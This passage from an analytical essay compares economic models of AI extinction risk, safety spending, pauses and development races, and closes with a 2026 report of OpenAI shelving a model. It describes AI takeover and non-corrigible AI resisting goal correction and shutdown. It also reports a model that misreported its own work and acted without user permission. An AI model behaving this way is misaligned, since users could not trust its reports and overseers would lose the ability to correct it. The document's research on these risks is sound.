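| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39% | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |

With all costs counted, the baseline answer of spending 15.8% is optimal for a risk of 10% rather than 1%. If the other baseline values stay the same, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the simulation, spending nothing would be best in roughly 85% of the draws, or in about half of them if the risk could be as high as 10%.

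Jones's broader conclusion is still correct for anyone who thinks the danger is fairly large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At those levels, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8% to 16% of GDP a year. But the model no longer supports his claim that a 1% risk and purely selfish motives are enough to justify large spending.

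The corrected model is probably too pessimistic about small budgets, because in Jones's formula the first billion dollars is barely more effective than the thousandth billion. In the baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley estimated that a package of that size would cut risk by at least 0.1 points, over 20 times as much, although their package covered several kinds of catastrophe. Funders can usually start with the most promising projects, so a modest budget may be well worth spending even if a budget of 8% of GDP is not.

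### What people spend now

There seems to be no reliable total for AI safety spending that includes companies and governments. Philanthropy is the best-documented part. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of grant-makers, lists about $0.55 billion of donations in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

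Companies also use their own computing power for safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Six percent of that would be $0.6 billion for the quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. This overstates what Anthropic spent on computing for safety, because much of the computing power serves customers, but it leaves out researchers' salaries.

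Together these amounts come to about $4 billion a year, or a little over 0.01% of American GDP. Even if other companies and governments spent ten times as much, the total would be well below the 1% of GDP that Jones considers justified in most scenarios.

A simpler test than Jones's model is to calculate how far spending must lower the chance of extinction to be worthwhile. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $4 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. Spending 1% of GDP for a year, or about $300 billion, would have to lower it by about one in 11,000. It is easy to believe that $4 billion would achieve the required reduction, but much less certain that $300 billion would. The case for spending several times more than today is therefore strong, but it depends on what the next few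 billion dollars would buy, and Jones's model provides little information about that.

### Growiec and Prettner's tree of outcomes

Jones treats extinction as a single event. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow it to happen in two ways, which they set out as a tree with four branching points. Transformative AI either arrives or does not, with probability p1 that it does. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions in society with probability p2. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p3, and people die out at once. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p4 that it is not "corrigible", meaning that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light. In that case the catastrophe comes later. The total is

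p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

An AI system could cause delayed extinction without being hostile. For example, it might pursue rapid growth that causes some form of pollution to build up slowly, and resist any change to its goals once people discovered the danger. "Doom" in the paper also includes permanent loss of human control.

The next table splits p(doom) into its two parts for four of the paper's illustrative scenarios. Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to match the overall estimates of well-known people in the field, who did not supply the individual probabilities.

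| Scenario | Chance of AI takeover | Immediate doom | Delayed doom | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every branch | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| AI certain to arrive, p2 and p3 30%, p4 50% | 30% | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| AI certain to arrive, p2 80%, p3 and p4 10% | 80% | 8% | 7.2% | 15% |
| AI 50% likely, every later step 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The first two scenarios have almost the same p(doom), but they call for different policies. In the second, more than half of the danger comes from an AI system that seems to work well at first, so testing it before release might not reveal the problem.

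In this model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore compares growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover with growth of, say, 30% a year after one. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept is about 45% when gamma is 1, 0.28% when gamma is 1.5 and 0.001% when gamma is 2.

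Growiec and Prettner prefer a gamma above 1 and conclude that a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Their conclusion is far more cautious than Jones's 2024 result, in which the acceptable risk with gamma at 2 was 4.9% for 10% growth and higher for faster growth.

### Why the two papers disagree

The difference comes almost entirely from how much each paper assumes a year of life is worth. To use the CRRA formula, an economist must specify how far today's consumption is above the level at which life is no better than death. The results in Growiec and Prettner's tables are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. This figure looks like a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars, which would mean that life becomes worth living at about one dollar a year.

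As in Jones's roulette model, a year of life is worth (C^(gamma − 1) − 1) / (gamma − 1) years' consumption. With C at 47,000 and gamma at 1.5, this is about (217 − 1) / 0.5, or roughly 430 years' consumption. With gamma at 2, it is about 47,000. Jones's 2024 figure, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks, was six years' consumption. At American consumption levels, a 40-year-old's remaining life would be worth nearly $1 billion with gamma at 1.5 and about $100 billion with gamma at 2, compared with the $10 million the agencies use.

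The acceptable risks change greatly if a year of life is worth six years' consumption today and everything else in *The Economics of p(doom)* stays the same. The last column below is a new calculation that appears in neither paper.

| Gamma | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's tables | Highest acceptable risk, their value | Highest acceptable risk, value of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 59% |
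| 1.5 | 430 years' | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years' | 0.001% | 8% |

The 8% comes from setting gamma to 2. A year of life is then worth C − 1 years' consumption, so if that value is six, C is 7. Expected welfare is 1/0.03 − (1/7)/(0.03 + g), where g is the growth rate. This gives 30.3 without AI and 32.9 with it, and 1 − 30.3/32.9 is about 8%. With C at 47,000, people already have more than 99.99% of the maximum possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing.

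Delayed extinction becomes more acceptable too. With gamma at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance that AI turns out not to be corrigible and kills everyone after 50 years. With a year of life worth six years' consumption, the planner would accept a 68% chance, and would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 63 years after the takeover. In the paper's own calibration, certain extinction is acceptable after 196 years.

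Most people would find both of these answers appalling. They follow from the 3% discount rate, which gives welfare 63 years from now only 15% of its full weight. So the recalculated limits are not a good guide to policy, even though they use a more realistic value of life. But with that value, the calculations no longer support the claim that any planner with a realistic gamma would refuse all but the safest AI. At a limit of 16%, the decision depends on which estimate of p(doom) is right, since the estimates in the paper range from below 0.01% to above 95%.

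A threshold of one dollar a year is clearly too low, but Jones's threshold (about $5,700 with gamma at 2) is too high. The formula has too few parameters to match both what people pay for safety and the value poor people place on their lives.

### Giving up most of consumption

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay for complete safety if AI could not be stopped. They compare a risky AI future with a safe one in which people permanently give up a fixed share of consumption. With gamma at 1, growth at 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they find the following limits on the share people would give up.

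| Danger removed | Highest acceptable price, share of consumption every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of each | 25% |

These prices are much less sensitive to the assumptions than the limits on acceptable risk are. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the price of removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction falls only from 87.5% to about 80%. With gamma at 1.5 or 2, it is about 90%, compared with almost 100% under the paper's calibration.

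The model tolerates such a large sacrifice because consumption grows so quickly. At 30% a year, it rises eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven eighths of it forever therefore means reaching each level of consumption about seven years later, a modest delay in exchange for removing a one in ten chance that everyone dies. The first few years would still be very hard, since people would start with an eighth of what they consume today.

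Growiec and Prettner contrast these figures with actual safety spending, which they call close to zero, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But they cite an estimate of $50 million for 2020, and philanthropic funding alone is now over 30 times that. More importantly, being willing to pay 87.5% of consumption for complete safety does not mean that anyone should spend that much. If the same money removed only a small part of the danger, a much smaller budget might be best. Unlike Growiec and Prettner's model, Jones's includes this distinction.

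They also claim that a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even if p(doom) were below 0.01%, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But that calculation assumes AI has already taken over, and in the scenario they built to match LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening. Under their formula, removing a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction is worth at most about 0.2% of consumption. That is still around $40 billion a year in the United States, roughly ten times the spending documented above, so their conclusion about underinvestment may hold even for an optimist, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

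### Can money buy safety?

Both papers' results depend on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and neither paper has evidence about this. Jones drew ξ from almost the whole range between useless and completely effective because he had no evidence to narrow it. Growiec and Prettner assume that some payment would bring the risk to zero, although they also write that nobody yet knows whether alignment is achievable.

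Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the spending in more detail. A laboratory divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. When it moves computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower starting risk. The extra safety research cuts the cumulative hazard by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

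That would be an excellent return, but it follows from Gan's assumption that safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later hazards. His results do show that the source of the computing power matters, because taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each advance, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new AI capabilities unchanged. Gan finds that committing to safety spending before anyone knows how well it works costs little, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. Nielsen's argument that much alignment research does speed them up is therefore a serious objection to large safety budgets.

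There may also be too few researchers to spend the money on. If each one cost $1 million a year, including computing power, 1% of American GDP would pay for about 300,000 of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. That number has grown, and AI systems can now do some of the research, but a sudden hundredfold increase in funding would probably pay for a lot of poor work. If Yudkowsky is right that safety research consists of insights that build on one another, extra money would help less than extra time.

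Growiec and Prettner give another reason to think that time and care matter more than money. An AI that had taken over would not let people switch it off or change its goals, so alignment would have to work the first time. Researchers normally improve a technology by watching it fail, and money helps mostly by paying for more attempts. With AI, money could still pay for experiments on weaker systems. The paper describes the industry's main plan as using each generation of AI to help align the next, which would work only if lessons from weaker systems carried over to stronger ones.

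Even effective safety measures may be underfunded. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that companies keep most of the profit from a more capable system, while the benefits of safety research go largely to rivals, other countries and future generations. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

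A society that believes it is probably doomed has less reason to pay for protection against any single danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that extinction risk makes people more impatient, because they expect less future to save for. People can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children who outlive them, but they cannot offset the risk that everyone dies. Suppose a safety measure brings the same benefit every year forever. At a discount rate of 2%, it is worth 50 times the yearly benefit. If people also face a 2% yearly risk of extinction that they can do nothing about, it is worth only 25 times the yearly benefit.

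In Jones's model, the best safety budget depends as much on φ, the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, as on the size of the risk. If spending can remove a tenth of a 10% risk, the best budget is the same as for a 1% risk that spending can remove completely. If spending can remove none of the risk, the best budget is zero however large the risk is, and people can lower the risk only by building AI later or not at all.

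## Whether to wait before adopting a dangerous technology

Waiting may reduce a risk that spending money cannot. It has value if the danger shrinks while people work on it, or if people learn something that changes their decision. Otherwise, it only postpones the same risk.

The chance to learn more about a technology can justify delaying it, even when adopting it now would be beneficial on average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a technology is safe and would add 100 units of welfare, and a 20% chance that it would do 300 units of permanent damage. Adopting it now gains 20 units on average. If a year of study would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the gain by 5%, waiting gains 76 units on average, because people would adopt the technology only if it was safe. This advantage depends on the damage being permanent. If people could abandon the technology without losing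 anything, they could adopt it first and learn from experience.

### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

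A planner who cares only about average results should switch a sector to the new technology when

this year's extra output > (chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if unable to switch back).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally good and the old one improves by 2% a year. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%. As long as no disaster happens, their equations give the following path.

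| Years from now | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best share of sectors using the new technology, if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, with the least harmful sectors switching first. Surprisingly, the faster-improving technology should take about 15 years longer to spread through the whole economy. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a sector that can't abandon it suffers that growing damage permanently. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500. Waiting another year gives up only that year's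 extra output. Faster improvement also makes the technology more useful, so its adoption is slightly ahead at year 20, but the risk of permanent damage soon outweighs this benefit.

Faster improvement calls for slower adoption only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper left this condition out of its abstract, and the published version added it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

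Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider firms that bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output bears only twice its output. By their equations, such firms would all adopt the slower-improving technology within about 30 years, compared with 43 in the planner's solution. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which might therefore be among the first to use it.

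A uniform tax on using the technology can slow adoption in every sector, but it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the technology in the most harmful sectors is better than leaving firms alone. Joshua Gans finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand, but liability would be little help against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

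The model probably exaggerates the value of waiting, because it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the 2.6% case, no sector adopts the technology for the first 18 years, yet people learn as much as if every sector had. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. The model also requires the technology to improve at a rate below the discount rate, so with a discount rate of 4% the model can't be applied to explosive growth.

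### Adding a pause to Jones's AI model

In Jones's simpler model, a planner decides how long to run a risky AI. Houlden extends the model by letting the planner pause before switching the AI on. During the pause, the economy grows at its usual 2% a year and safety research lowers the yearly risk of running the AI afterwards. A pause therefore lets the planner run the AI for longer, but delays the faster growth that the AI brings. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about a tenth each year, a five-year pause lowers it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%.

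Houlden originally reported that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he posted a correction because his code had settled on a local optimum, an answer better than others close to it but not the best overall. With the code corrected, some pause was also best in other cases.

A new, similar calculation shows how the best length of pause depends on the speed of safety progress. It assumes a gamma of 2, a 2% discount rate, 30% growth while the AI runs, and a year of life worth six years of consumption today.

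| Fall in the yearly risk for each year of pause | Best pause | Yearly risk when the AI starts | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 9 years | 0.62% | 3.4 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 14 years | 0.22% | 6.4 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 11 years | 0.09% | 9.6 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5 years | 0.02% | 14.5 | 0.3% |

The pause is longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very fast, a few years are enough, and when it is slower than about 4% a year, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile. These pauses are long partly because a planner with a gamma of 2 puts little value on getting richer sooner. The calculation leaves out state risk from other technologies, which would continue during the pause. As Houlden notes, a pause by itself does not make AI safer, so it has to come with safety research.

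### Counting the people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom treats the deaths during a delay as its main harm. His 2026 paper puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it.

Suppose that a launch carries a one-off 5% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 4.5%. If survivors of the launch can expect to live another 1,400 years, this half-point reduction adds 7 years of expected life per person. But about 2.5% of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 95% chance of living those 1,400 years. This lowers expected life by about 33 years per person, or 32 after counting the year lived while waiting. Under Bostrom's model, it is therefore better to launch immediately.

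At this rate of safety progress, waiting is worthwhile in his model only while the risk is above about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years.

The same half-point reduction in risk can justify a much longer wait if the decision-maker judges outcomes by a different standard. The next table applies several standards to the 5% example. The rows based on Jones's model use his richer version, with gamma at 2 and AI raising growth to 10%.

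| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive (Bostrom) | None | 5% |
| Total welfare, if AI also halves the death rate (Jones) | None | 5% |
| Total welfare, if AI does not lengthen lives (Jones) | 14 years | 1.2% |
| Humanity's survival, with a state risk of 0.18% a year that AI would end | 10 years | 1.7% |
| Humanity's survival, with a state risk of 0.1% a year that AI would end | 16 years | 0.9% |

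The second row is almost a tie, so slightly faster safety progress would make waiting better. In the last two rows, the only downside of waiting a year is another year of exposure to other dangers. A 0.5-point reduction in risk is much larger than the 0.1 points this exposure adds, so waiting is worthwhile until the yearly reduction shrinks to about the size of the state risk.

In a comment on the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the standard in the first row was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

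The case for speed also weakens if medicine improves without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years does at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer by decades.

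His more detailed models support moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch and then pausing briefly, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve unusually fast for about a year at that point, because researchers can test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In one scenario, where such a system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause once it is ready is about nine months.

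If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, choosing the launch date based on safety tests is better than fixing it in advance. In a version of the same five-year scenario where the starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to wait when the tests go badly.

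### When rivals keep going

All these models have a single decision-maker. If only one developer pauses, its rivals may build the same technology slightly later and with less care.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models such a race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's level of precaution. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

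Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount d. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can win by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team is willing to lose only if s is at most

d / e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can take only a fifth of full precautions, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2 instead, it can take full precautions.

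The table gives average results from the model's equations when the teams' skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams and greater enmity make the race more dangerous. Information about skill also makes it more dangerous on average, because a leader that knows its lead is small has to skimp on safety. But a leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful.

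Katja Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that AI development differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may die too. A developer who believes the danger is high gains little by winning. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, and few people would say that if the disaster were human extinction. *To Regulate Or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that the same rules do not suit every race, because the effect of risk-taking depends on the race's length. When victory is close, teams that ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. When it is far off, society can sometimes benefit from more risk-taking.

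The model also has one prize and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can profit from second place. The model is stronger evidence that a small lead limits how careful a developer can be than that any particular pause will fail.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement. For example, the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military projects. It could also let chips and algorithms accumulate, so that AI advances more abruptly when the pause ends.

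*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that makes launching AGI safer could lead a selfish actor to launch it sooner.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

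The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a more capable model because it did poorly in safety tests, as Bostrom's rule would require. It is weaker evidence that one company can pause alone without losing too much. Industry leaders were already calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

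The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned debut. OpenAI said the new model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A few weeks' wait evidently did not leave OpenAI far behind, but the episode is little evidence of what would be lost in a delay of several years.

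Holding back a release is also different from halting development. OpenAI told the Journal that it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Nobody knows whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra lowered the risk of a catastrophe, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released it.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. An AI model that misleads its users about its work harms the company's own customers, so much of the damage from releasing it would fall on OpenAI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, firms already take that kind of damage into account. A harder test of whether a company will wait would be an AI model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.
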